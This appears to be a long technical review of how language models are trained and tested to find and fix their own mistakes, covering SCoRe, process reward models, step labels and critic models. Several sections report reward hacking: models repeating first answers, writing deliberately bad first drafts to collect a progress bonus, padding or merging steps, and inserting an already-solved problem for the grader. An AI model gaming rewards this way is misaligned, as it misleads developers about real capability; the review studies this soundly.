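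1. Keep the trace up to the step that the diagnosis names.
2. Correct only that step, have the model continue from there 100 times, and count the right answers.
3. Put the original step back, continue another 100 times, and count again.
4. Subtract the second count from the first to get the gain from the correction.
5. Do the same for other steps chosen at random, and compare the gains.

Without a comparison run that restores the original step, a model could score well by always naming an early step. Suppose a diagnosis of the remainder problem wrongly blames the early substitution n = 7k + 2. The "correction" just rewords it, and the model redoes everything afterwards and gets the right answer 60 times out of 100. Resuming from the original wording also gives 60 right answers out of 100, so the correction made no difference.

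Here are invented results for the duck problem:

| Step | Right answers, original step | Right answers, corrected or reworded step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 3 = 48 | 12 | 85 | +73 |
| 48 − 3 = 45 | 11 | 12 | +1 |
| 45 − 4 = 41 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 × 41 = 82 | 2 | 3 | +1 |

If the diagnosis names the multiplication, the gain for that step is 73 points, while the other steps average less than 1. If the diagnosis is "41 is too many" and names the third step, the gain for that step is zero, while the others average 25.

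The result depends heavily on what counts as a correction. Replacing the third step with "16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs are left" would solve nearly the whole problem and make that step look like the source of the error. The replacement should do only what the original step did, which here is to subtract four eggs from the number above. Someone other than the model being tested should write it, following the same rules whether the model named the step or it was picked at random.

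The test also needs many continuations. With 100 for each count, the standard error of a gain can be about 5 points, and with ten it can be about 15. A small gain doesn't always mean the location is wrong. The model may be unable to finish the problem even from a correct step, a second error may make the answer wrong, or the model may routinely notice and fix the original error. The test also doesn't check the stated cause, so a diagnosis could name the multiplication, give a wrong reason for it, and get the same 73 points.

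### Why keyword counts fail

Counting words like "wait" is far cheaper than any of this. A more refined version is the Effective Reflection Ratio, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, introduced alongside a method for training models on critiques of their own answers. It is the share of all reflection keywords that fall in correct responses:

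ERR = Σ (correctᵢ × keywordsᵢ) / Σ keywordsᵢ

Here correctᵢ is 1 if response i is right and 0 otherwise. Every keyword in a right response counts as effective, even if the reflection had no effect.

Suppose a model writes 100 responses, with 8 keywords in each correct one and 20 in each wrong one, and its reflections never catch an error. If 40 responses are correct, the ratio of keywords in correct responses to all keywords is 320/1,520, or 0.21. If training then improves the model's first attempts so that 60 are correct, the ratio nearly doubles to 480/1,280, or 0.38, even though the reflections still catch no errors.

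The published figures show the same dependence on accuracy. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter model had a ratio of 0.26 on AIME 2024, where it got 55.6% right, and 0.65 on an easier benchmark, where it got 91.9% right. After the full training, its AIME accuracy rose to 63.1% and its ratio to 0.50. If right and wrong responses had kept the same relative number of keywords, the rise in accuracy alone would have raised the ratio to about 0.32. The rest of the increase could simply be due to wrong responses containing fewer "waits".

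A count of remarks would be more informative if it excluded those that make no checkable claim. The error-detection program in *When the Chain Breaks* does this by classifying comments like "This seems reasonable" as unverifiable. Someone still has to check whether the remaining claims are true.

### Models judging their own work

ProcessBench presents a model with other models' solutions. Models may find it harder to diagnose their own errors, because they can be more lenient towards what they have just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models rate the same work in different positions in a conversation. In one format, a software patch appeared in a new conversation as if the user had supplied it. In the others, the model rated the patch in the same response where it wrote it, or in its next turn.

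The measure was the chance that the model would rate a patch that passed its tests higher than one that failed. This was 0.99 in the fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its own patch in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. The ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Simply telling a model that it had written the patch typically changed the rating by no more than half a point out of ten. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) seems to conflict with this, since all ten judges rated work labelled as their own higher than work labelled as another's. Both results can be true if labels have a small, consistent effect and the model's position in the conversation has a larger one. The tasks also differed, and the second experiment included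 ratings for originality.

One precaution is to test each trace twice, once immediately after the model writes it and once in a fresh conversation, and to report detection and false-alarm rates for each condition. The test needs mistakes that the model itself made, because Khullar and colleagues found that the bias on code often vanished when another model had written the code. Pasting ProcessBench solutions into the model's own turn would therefore not be enough. An answer checker or software tests can supply rough verdict labels, but locating the mistakes requires human annotators or the step-correction test.

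## Training over two attempts

If a model answers each problem twice, an answer checker can show whether the second answer improved on the first. Kumar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, based SCoRe on this comparison. The checker scores both answers during training but isn't used at test time. The instruction before the second attempt doesn't reveal whether the first was right either, so the model must decide for itself whether to change its answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.

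Kumar and colleagues started from Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. The model answered 52.6% of them correctly on its first attempt, but only 41.4% after being asked to look for errors and try again. On the second attempt, it corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

### Why imitating corrections failed

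The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful correction. Kumar and colleagues collected many two-attempt traces from the base model and made training data from them in two ways. The first, based on a method called STaR, kept only traces in which the second attempt fixed the first. The second, which they call Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem and presented the right one as the correction. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave its answer unchanged.

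| Training | First answers right | Second answers right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

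(The last two columns are shares of all problems.) The plain STaR data contained no examples of a right answer left unchanged, and the resulting model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than the base model did. Adding such examples prevented most of these errors but also halved the number of corrections. With Pair-SFT, adding them stopped the model from correcting any wrong answers or changing any right answers to wrong ones.

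Fine-tuning also suffered from distribution shift. The examples contain the base model's mistakes, but training changes the model, which then makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the base model and worse at correcting its own. On code, Pair-SFT also raised the success rate on faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

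### Why plain reinforcement learning collapsed

Reinforcement learning avoids the shift because the model always practises on its current mistakes. Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest version, which rewards the model when its second answer is right. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to give its best answer first and then usually keep it with little or no change, a pattern called behavior collapse.

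Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to improve on its first answer or by learning to get the first answer right and repeat it. Only learning to improve helps with new problems that the model gets wrong at first, but the reward doesn't favour that strategy.

The base model revises badly, which further strengthens the incentive to repeat its first answer. On the second attempt, it corrected just under 10% of its wrong answers and changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. It scored 41.4%, but would have scored 52.6% if it had copied every first answer. The easiest way to earn more reward is therefore to stop revising, and once a model rarely revises, training has few successful revisions to reinforce.

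*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on single answers tend to repeat their initial answer when a user asks them to try again.

### The two stages of SCoRe

Stage I makes repetition unprofitable. The model earns reward only for its second answer, while a penalty holds its first attempt close to what the base model would have written:

maximize the average of r₂ − β₂ × KL(first attempt, base model)

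r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for the first attempt have moved from the base model's. For MATH, Kumar and colleagues set β₂ to 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary penalty on drift. If about 53% of first answers are still right, copying them makes only about 53% of second answers right. To do better, the model has to write second attempts that differ from its first ones.

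Stage II then trains both attempts. The first earns r₁, its own correctness. The second earns its correctness plus a bonus for progress:

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The bonus is positive when a wrong answer becomes right, negative when a right answer becomes wrong, and zero otherwise. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10.

After both stages, the model got 60.0% of the MATH problems right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The change between attempts went from −11.2 points in the base model to +4.4, a gain of 15.6. Of this, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones (1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%) and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers (5.8%, up from 4.6%). A model that always repeated its first answer would have gained 11.2 points by the same measure.

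The 1.2 points are too low a measure of the improvement in correction, because SCoRe's model had fewer wrong first answers to fix. The share of them it corrected rose from about 9.5% to 14.5%, and the remaining ones were probably harder to fix too. But the model corrected only roughly 23 of 237 wrong answers before training and 29 of 200 after, so the difference could well be due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

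| Version | First answers right | Second answers right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Trained on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Training over two attempts matters most. Stage I and the bonus each seem to add about two points to the change, but that is only around ten problems out of 500, too few to rank them reliably.

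In the code results, by contrast, most of SCoRe's advantage came from real corrections. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short Python tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval, without showing it the test results. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts with SCoRe, and from 53.7% to 56.7% with the base model. The SCoRe model corrected 15.2% of problems on its second attempt, compared with 7.9% for the base model, and spoiled 3.0%, compared with 4.9%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, but these results are the better evidence that SCoRe can teach a model to correct wrong answers as well as leave right ones unchanged.

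### Does the bonus pay for early mistakes?

With α = 2, which keeps the arithmetic small, the four possible outcomes earn:

| First answer, then second | First attempt's reward | Second attempt's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | 0 + 2 × (−1) = −2 | −1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 + 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

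The total reward is 3 for a mistake followed by a correction, but only 2 for two correct attempts. With α = 10, the totals are 11 and 2. If training gave this total to every token in both attempts, the model could earn more by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it.

This wouldn't always pay, since a model that makes a mistake may fail to fix it. Let ρ be the share of wrong first answers that the model fixes and δ the share of right ones that it spoils. A right first answer then has an expected total of 2 − δ(1 + α), and a wrong one has ρ(1 + α). The wrong answer is worth more when

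ρ + δ > 2 / (1 + α)

For α = 10, the threshold is 18%. SCoRe's final rates add up to about 17% on MATH, just under the threshold, and about 38% on HumanEval. A deliberate mistake would also be much easier to fix than an honest one, because the model could already know the right answer.

SCoRe avoids this problem because the bonus never reaches the first attempt's tokens directly. Kumar and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used only the instantaneous reward, so training credits each attempt with its own reward alone. The tokens of a first answer receive 0 if it is wrong and 1 if it is right, whatever happens in the second attempt, and no token receives the summed rewards of 3 and 2.

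This routing also changes what the bonus does. The second attempt's reward can be rewritten as

(1 + α)r₂ − αr₁

By the time the model begins its second attempt, r₁ is fixed, and subtracting a fixed amount doesn't change the average update, which is also why GRPO can subtract a baseline. So on average, the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the second answer's reward by 1 + α, or by 11 with Kumar and colleagues' setting. In the table, for example, a right second answer earns 3 more than a wrong one whether the first answer was right or wrong. The bonus therefore gives the second attempt more weight relative to the first attempt and the penalty on drift, but it doesn't make correcting a mistake more valuable than keeping a right answer.

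Kumar and colleagues tried passing credit back by giving the first attempt 80% of the second's reward, with α = 1, and the model collapsed into repeating itself. Those settings couldn't have rewarded deliberate mistakes, though, because the first attempt's credit was 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂, which still favours a correct first answer.

### Why first answers can stop improving

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, analyse the incentive in general terms. If a is the share of first answers that are right, the expected share of right final answers is

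ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

When only the final answer is rewarded, a right first answer raises the expected reward by only 1 − ρ − δ, where ρ is the chance that the model fixes a wrong first answer and δ is the chance that it spoils a right one. At SCoRe's HumanEval rates, this would be about 0.62. Rewarding only improvement is worse, because the expected reward, ρ − (ρ + δ)a, falls as the first-answer accuracy a rises.

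Lin and colleagues tested this on questions about videos. A 7-billion-parameter model watched a coarse preview, gave an answer, decided whether to look at more frames, and then confirmed or revised its answer. In the baseline, every token in the trace received the same reward, based on final correctness plus a bonus for fixing a mistake. This training increased the gain from reflection by 0.8 to 4.0 points on three benchmarks, but first-answer accuracy hardly changed (−0.1, 0.0 and −0.4 points). They call this "confidence erosion", though "stagnation" would describe these figures better.

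When Lin and colleagues credited first answers only for their own correctness, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 60.3% to 61.0% for first answers and from 60.8% to 61.6% for final answers. SCoRe assigns credit in this way, but they argue that it is not enough, because the same weights produce both answers and an update that improves revision can still make first answers worse. Their full method also trains the model towards first answers that an earlier model got right, and removes the part of each reflection update that conflicts with first-answer training. It reached 64.2% on first answers and 64.5% on final answers.

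Some of that further gain may come from extra teaching on known right answers, and Lin and colleagues ran each configuration only once, on one model. SCoRe's own results show little sign of damage to first answers. On MATH, 60.0% of first answers were right both with and without the bonus, compared with 61.8% when Kumar and colleagues trained on single attempts.

### A model that wrote bad first drafts

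*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest case of a model exploiting a progress bonus. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained to write code that reproduces a chart from an image. After the first attempt, the model receives the chart its code drew, or an error message if the code failed. Correcting the code with this feedback is easier than intrinsic self-correction because the model has real evidence about its mistake.

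They used GRPO and compared several rewards. In the first three rows below, every token in both attempts received the same credit. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the text, colours, layout and chart type match the original.

| Training | First programs that ran | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for second score only | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
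| The same, plus a bonus for improving | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| The same bonus, plus half the first score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt | 91.7% | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then reward for second score only | 94.3% | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

Without a bonus, the model repeated its first program nearly half the time. With one, it learned to write very poor first programs and then improve them. The share of charts that improved rose from 3.4% to 87.5%, but the quality of the final charts barely changed, so improvement between attempts greatly overstated the training's success. Rewarding the first score as well stopped the model from writing such poor first programs, but it went back to repeating its first attempt.

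To prevent attempts from gaining an advantage by starting from a worse draft, the first stage of training gave every second attempt in a GRPO group the same first program and trained only the second attempts. The second stage trained both attempts together. It kept most of the model's new tendency to revise and reached the highest final score.

*Learning to Correct* (2026) finds that scoring each attempt only against others at the same stage gives a cleaner signal than giving the whole trace one score, but that a naive version of this is biased towards the first attempt at the expense of correction. The paper's method reweights the attempts to compensate.

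### Smaller models

SCoRe's first stage assumes that the model can already write a second attempt that differs from its first. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that this assumption fails for models with about a billion parameters. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with this stage, the penalty on first attempts grew out of control and the reward fell to zero.

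They suspected that the two attempts were too alike. Of Qwen's wrong second attempts, 93% were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. When the attempts are this similar, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing, which works against the reward. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen to write two different programs before Stage I, which then trained without collapsing.

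Their own method, CoCoS, drops the penalty and changes the reward to r₂ − r₁/2, where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests passed by the first and second programs. Every token in both attempts receives this reward, so CoCoS can also reward early mistakes. The reward is 1 when the first program fails every test and the second passes them all, but only 0.5 when both programs pass every test.

Even so, the trained Qwen model's first programs were right 45.0% of the time on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and its second programs 54.2%. On 11.0% of the problems it corrected a wrong program, and on 1.8% it replaced a right program with a wrong one. The model's weakness at fixing mistakes probably kept the reward from encouraging them. It repaired only about a fifth of its wrong programs, so a wrong first attempt had an expected reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.46 for a right one. For a model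 that could fix half its mistakes, the two expected rewards would be about equal. When Cho and colleagues rewarded only the difference, r₂ − r₁, training did make first answers less accurate. A reward that doesn't encourage mistakes in a weak model may therefore start to do so as the model gets better at fixing them.

A "correction" can involve very little. In one of their examples, the model wrote a correct function to test for duplicates but gave it a name that the tests didn't recognise, then changed the name on its second attempt and passed. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a related problem with written answers, where accuracy can change between attempts because a program became more or less able to extract the answer from the text. Counts of wrong-to-right answers, including SCoRe's, can mix such cases with corrections to the reasoning.

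### Two answers and no diagnosis

On MATH, SCoRe's instruction for the second attempt includes the sentence "Only output the final solution!" The model is therefore not supposed to write a verdict, a location or a cause, and writing them would not change the reward. In the remainder problem, the second attempt reached the right answer without a diagnosis, and with α = 2 its reward is 3. The reward would also be 3 if the attempt had included "192 is not 1 modulo 7, because 7 × 27 is 189" before the right answer.

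The model might still learn to find its errors silently, if this helps it to fix them. Some of Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the second attempt does more than an independent retry would. With a majority vote over 32 solutions per problem, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all 32 were separate attempts, and by 10.5 points when they were 16 attempts and one revision of each. Kumar and colleagues also describe cases in which the model kept the correct parts of a solution and changed the incorrect ones.

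But they noticed that the model tended to show more steps in its calculations on the second attempt. A model that has learned to work more carefully the second time would improve its answers without identifying where its first attempt went wrong. One could test for this by replacing the first attempt with an unrelated wrong solution to the same problem. If the second answers were just as accurate, the model would not be using the details of its own mistake.

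Models asked to revise an answer may, by default, solve the problem again from scratch. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, none specially trained in correction, on revising their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions. For four of the models, revising was statistically no better than answering again from scratch, and for the fifth it was slightly worse. People who revised their own answers to the same questions improved from 83% to 88% on average.

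SCoRe's greatest success is that its models rarely change right answers to wrong ones, but this doesn't show that they can tell right work from wrong either. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe, then had other models argue against their answers. The trained models gave better first answers but abandoned right ones about as often as the base models did. Abbasloo and Cheng were comparing SCoRe with their own method, and an opposing argument is a harder test than SCoRe's mild instruction. Still, a model that could verify its own working should have abandoned right answers less often.

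If someone only wants the right answer, a careful new solution is as good as a repair of the first one. Training a model to diagnose its mistakes requires instructing it to give a diagnosis and basing the reward on whether that diagnosis is accurate, or at least on whether it leads to a successful repair.

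## Rewarding the right step: process reward models, step labels and inserted errors

A training procedure can reward a model for identifying the mistaken step only if it has a record of which step was wrong. This record is usually a set of step labels, which mark each step of a worked solution as right or wrong. Researchers first gathered step labels to train process reward models.

A simple process reward model reads the problem and the solution up to some step, then outputs a probability p that this step is right. Its training loss is −log p if the label is "right" and −log(1 − p) if the label is "wrong". If the model outputs 0.9 for a wrong step, the loss is 2.3. If training lowers that output to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.2. Many newer versions write out their reasons before they judge a step.

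### Where step labels come from

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). After filtering, it has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to math problems. Labelers had to agree with reference labels at least 75% of the time to qualify. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), most of the labels went to wrong solutions that the process reward model in use at the time had scored highly. This focused human effort on mistakes the model missed, but it also means the dataset reflects the weaknesses of a 2023 model.

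*AutoPRM* (2024) describes a common way to label steps. Annotators find the first significant error, then mark every step before it right and every later step wrong, so the labels switch at the error. In the duck problem, this convention labels 48 − 3 = 45 "wrong" even though the subtraction is correct.

Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. It estimates a step's quality by sampling continuations after that step and checking whether they reach the right answer, as described in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). To turn the success rate into a label, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which applies the idea to writing software tests, labels a first step right if at least half of the continuations succeed. It labels most later steps by comparing the success rate after the step with the rate before it.

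Here is that rule on the remainder problem, with invented success rates and a made-up threshold of 0.8 for the ratio:

| Step | Right answers in 10 continuations | Ratio to previous rate | Sampled label | Is the step true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute n = 7k + 2 | 8 | – | Right | Yes |
| Reduce the product to 4·6·8 | 8 | 1.00 | Right | Yes |
| 4·6·8 = 192 | 5 | 0.63 | Wrong | Yes |
| 192 ≡ 1 (mod 7) | 2 | 0.40 | Wrong | No |

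The multiplication is correct, but it leaves the model with a division that it often gets wrong. A low success rate therefore shows only that this model seldom reaches the right answer from a step, not that the step is false. If we used these labels to reward diagnosis, a model that correctly blamed "192 ≡ 1" would lose reward because the labels mark the multiplication as the mistake. The step-correction test would not mark the multiplication as a mistake, because rewording a true step doesn't raise the success rate.

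Chance adds more false labels. Suppose a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 80%. About 12% of the time, ten continuations will still produce six or fewer right answers, few enough for the step to be labeled "wrong". Hard problems also lead to false labels. If the model solves a problem only 30% of the time, its success rate after a good first step will usually still be below one half.

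The method can also miss real errors, because a false step keeps a high success rate if the model usually notices the mistake and fixes it. These labels may therefore catch fewer errors as models get better at correcting themselves. In the work on software tests, the researchers inspected 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46.

Sampling needs a known answer, but in *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement by having a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter process reward model on the checks that matched the majority. It scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 with a single check and 66.4 when the checking model could see the right answer. Seeing the answer helped, but they report that it also misled the checker, which accepted flawed steps in solutions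 whose final answer was right and rejected sound steps in solutions whose final answer was wrong.

Voting removes random mistakes but not mistakes that the checks share. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with single checks 76% of the time and with the votes 89%. If the 16 checks had made independent mistakes, each with a 24% chance of error on every step, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Much of the remaining error probably comes from steps that the checking model tends to misjudge.

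Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues labeled 152,005 proof steps without human annotators by using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Claude models wrote proofs in which each sentence came with its own formal step. The models did not receive Lean's output, so the errors were their own. Where Lean rejected a step, a second model classified the error as one in the mathematics or only in the formal code.

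The labels for wrong steps are less reliable than the use of a formal checker might suggest. In a blind audit of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, another Claude model judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these were correct steps whose formal version had failed.

### Scoring steps or rewarding a stated location

Step labels can be used to train a model to avoid bad steps or to identify them. If a process reward model gives "192 ≡ 1" a low score and training makes that line less likely, the model being trained learns to avoid a bad step without having to write anything about the mistake. Rewarding diagnosis requires the model to name a faulty step, which the training procedure then compares with the labels. Neither use checks the stated cause, so a model that wrote "the last line is wrong because I misread the question"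 on the remainder problem would receive full credit for location whether or not it had misread the question.

Rahman and colleagues' reinforcement learning belongs to the first kind. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when their best process reward model supplied the reward, and 43.9% when an answer checker did. But the process reward model's reward used only its final verdict on the solution. Another version did not penalize correct steps in failed solutions or credit wrong steps in successful ones. It reached 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, about 3 points above the version that used only the verdict.

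Rewarding the share of correct steps went badly. The reward was

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

A failed solution with one bad step in four earns 0.30. If the model splits the good steps until the solution has 20 steps, it earns 0.38 for the same mistake. Models learned to pad their solutions this way. Under a different formula that divided each step's reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step. With no rules on format, they added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the process reward model graded that one.

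Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' training belongs to the second kind. Their verifier reads a proof, labels every step, and gives an overall verdict. For a proof with an error, its reward is

0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. Multiplying them usually prevents the verifier from scoring well by giving every step the same label. The formula still gives generous credit for rejecting only the steps that follow from a mistake. In the duck problem, where all four steps count as wrong, a verifier that rejects only the last two has an R_i of 0.5 and earns 0.65, even though it missed the original mistake, the decision to multiply.

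They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in three ways and tested it on their own held-out proofs and on ProcessBench:

| Training | Proofs with every step label right | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 74.3 |
| Solving problems, reward for the final answer | 48.3% | 71.2 |
| Judging steps, PRM800K labels | 60.3% | 83.0 |
| Judging steps, Lean labels | 74.7% | 74.9 |

The second row directly tests whether training on answers also teaches a model to find errors. This model went from solving 30.0% of validation problems to 47.5%, but it did not get better at judging steps on any of the five benchmarks. It was judging other models' solutions, though, and a larger model might transfer more of what it learns from solving to checking.

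Each set of step labels did best on test data resembling its own. On the other three benchmarks, the Lean labels did better by 4 to 10 points. The Lean data also give each error a type, such as a missing case or an unjustified assumption. The type roughly records the error's cause, but the reward does not use it.

### A model that critiques each of its own steps

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow each step of its reasoning with a short critique and a score of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The model first learned this format from about 5,000 examples in which GPT-5 had critiqued and scored every step.

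Reinforcement learning then combined rewards for a correct final answer, for following the format, and for the critiques. The critique reward was 1 if the model's score for its final answer agreed with the answer checker. Only the critique tokens received this reward, so the model couldn't raise it by changing how it solved the problem. The reinforcement learning itself used no labels on intermediate steps. Xu and colleagues expected the reward on the last critique to improve earlier critiques, much as a reward on the final answer can improve earlier reasoning.

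| Training | Wrong steps detected | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 31.1% | 94.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 31.6% | 93.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 57.3% | 85.1% |

The rise from 31.6% to 57.3% therefore comes from comparing two kinds of reinforcement learning, which isolates the effect of the critique reward fairly well. The model trained with the critique reward also rejected more correct steps, 14.9% instead of 6.1%, but rejecting more steps overall doesn't explain the whole gain. If the comparison model had rejected extra steps at random until it caught 57.3% of the wrong ones, it would have rejected about 41% of the correct ones too.

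The test labels came from GPT-5-mini, and there were no human labels to check them against. On one benchmark, Xu and colleagues compared them with labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5-mini labelled 19.2% of the steps wrong, and Claude labelled 10.1% wrong. The published rates imply that Claude labelled as correct more than half of the steps that GPT-5-mini labelled wrong. The trained model's F1 was nearly the same with either set of labels (71.0 or 71.4), so the improvement probably isn't an artefact of GPT-5-mini labelling more steps wrong. The absolute rates are less certain. Even by GPT-5-mini's labels, about half of the steps that the trained model rejected were correct.

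The reward also doesn't directly encourage the model to blame the right step. Suppose the model rejects the correct substitution n = 7k + 2, accepts the incorrect step "192 ≡ 1", and then rejects the final answer. The final score is right, so every critique token gets the full critique reward. Accurate step critiques can still become more common if they help the model judge the final answer, and the results suggest that this happened to some extent. But the model still accepted 57% of its wrong final answers, even though the reward checked only its judgement of the final answer.

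Xu and colleagues did not score the written justifications. They show examples in which the model correctly explains an error, such as a misread condition, and one in which it approves a conversion of 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million.

They also tried using the model's own step scores as a dense reward, which gives feedback on each step. The average accuracy of single attempts rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. The largest improvements were on two small benchmarks. One was AIME 2024, where accuracy rose by 2.5 points and repeated tests of the same model had a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

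Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward may need better shaping, but they do not isolate what went wrong. The critic was probably too inaccurate, since penalising the steps it rejects would penalise about as many correct steps as wrong ones. The formula may also reward padding, because it adds up the normalised scores of all later steps. If the critic approves 77% of steps, each approved step adds about 0.55 to the advantage of the steps before it. Ten trivial approved steps would add 5.5, or about 2.7 after their weighting of 0.5, which is slightly more than the largest advantage a right answer can earn in a group of eight.

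### Locating an error by a drop in reward

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, locate mistakes with a critic trained without step labels. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The critic learns to distinguish two sets of traces. The first contains expert solutions and the reasoning model's own traces that reach the expert's answer. The second contains traces that reach a different answer and expert solutions with inserted errors.

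The critic gives each token a probability D of belonging to the good set, and the token's reward is log D − log(1 − D). To locate an error, Fanconi and colleagues look for the largest fall in reward from one token to the next. If D drops from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, the reward falls from 2.2 to −1.4.

They tested this on correct solutions to grade-school problems, changing one number or operator in each and leaving the final answer alone. The highest published figure comes from a critic that scored the text in blocks of 15 tokens and located 86.1% of errors to within seven tokens. Random guessing would have scored about 56% on that measure. The results for critics that scored every token are more informative. The best came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

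Fanconi and colleagues illustrate the method on natural errors, but they measured its performance only on inserted ones. Since the critic's training data also contained altered expert solutions, the critic may partly have learned to spot edits. A drop in reward also doesn't explain what went wrong.

Scoring every token often worked poorly for training the model that solves the problems, even though the scores could point to errors. On the same grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% accuracy with a reward on every token and 85.8% with a reward on the last token only. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy.

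### Errors with a known cause

A reward can check both the location and the cause of an inserted error, since both are known. Suppose we change 192 ≡ 3 to 192 ≡ 1 in a correct solution to the remainder problem. A program could then check that the model names that line and gives 3 as the correct remainder. For a subtler error, such as a bad plan, a person or another model could compare the diagnosis with the explanation from whoever inserted the error. The training data would also need unaltered solutions, or the model could learn to report an error in every solution.

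The best-known example is CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI researchers trained to critique code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each bug as if they had found it in a review. They gave the contractors an earlier critic to test the bugs on, and asked them to make each bug subtle enough that this critic missed it at least once in three tries.

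The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it invented bugs or complained about trivia, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well with it. Because the raters knew the actual bug, they could mark down a critique that pointed to the right line but explained the bug incorrectly. The explanation could therefore affect the reward, but only through the raters' overall judgement.

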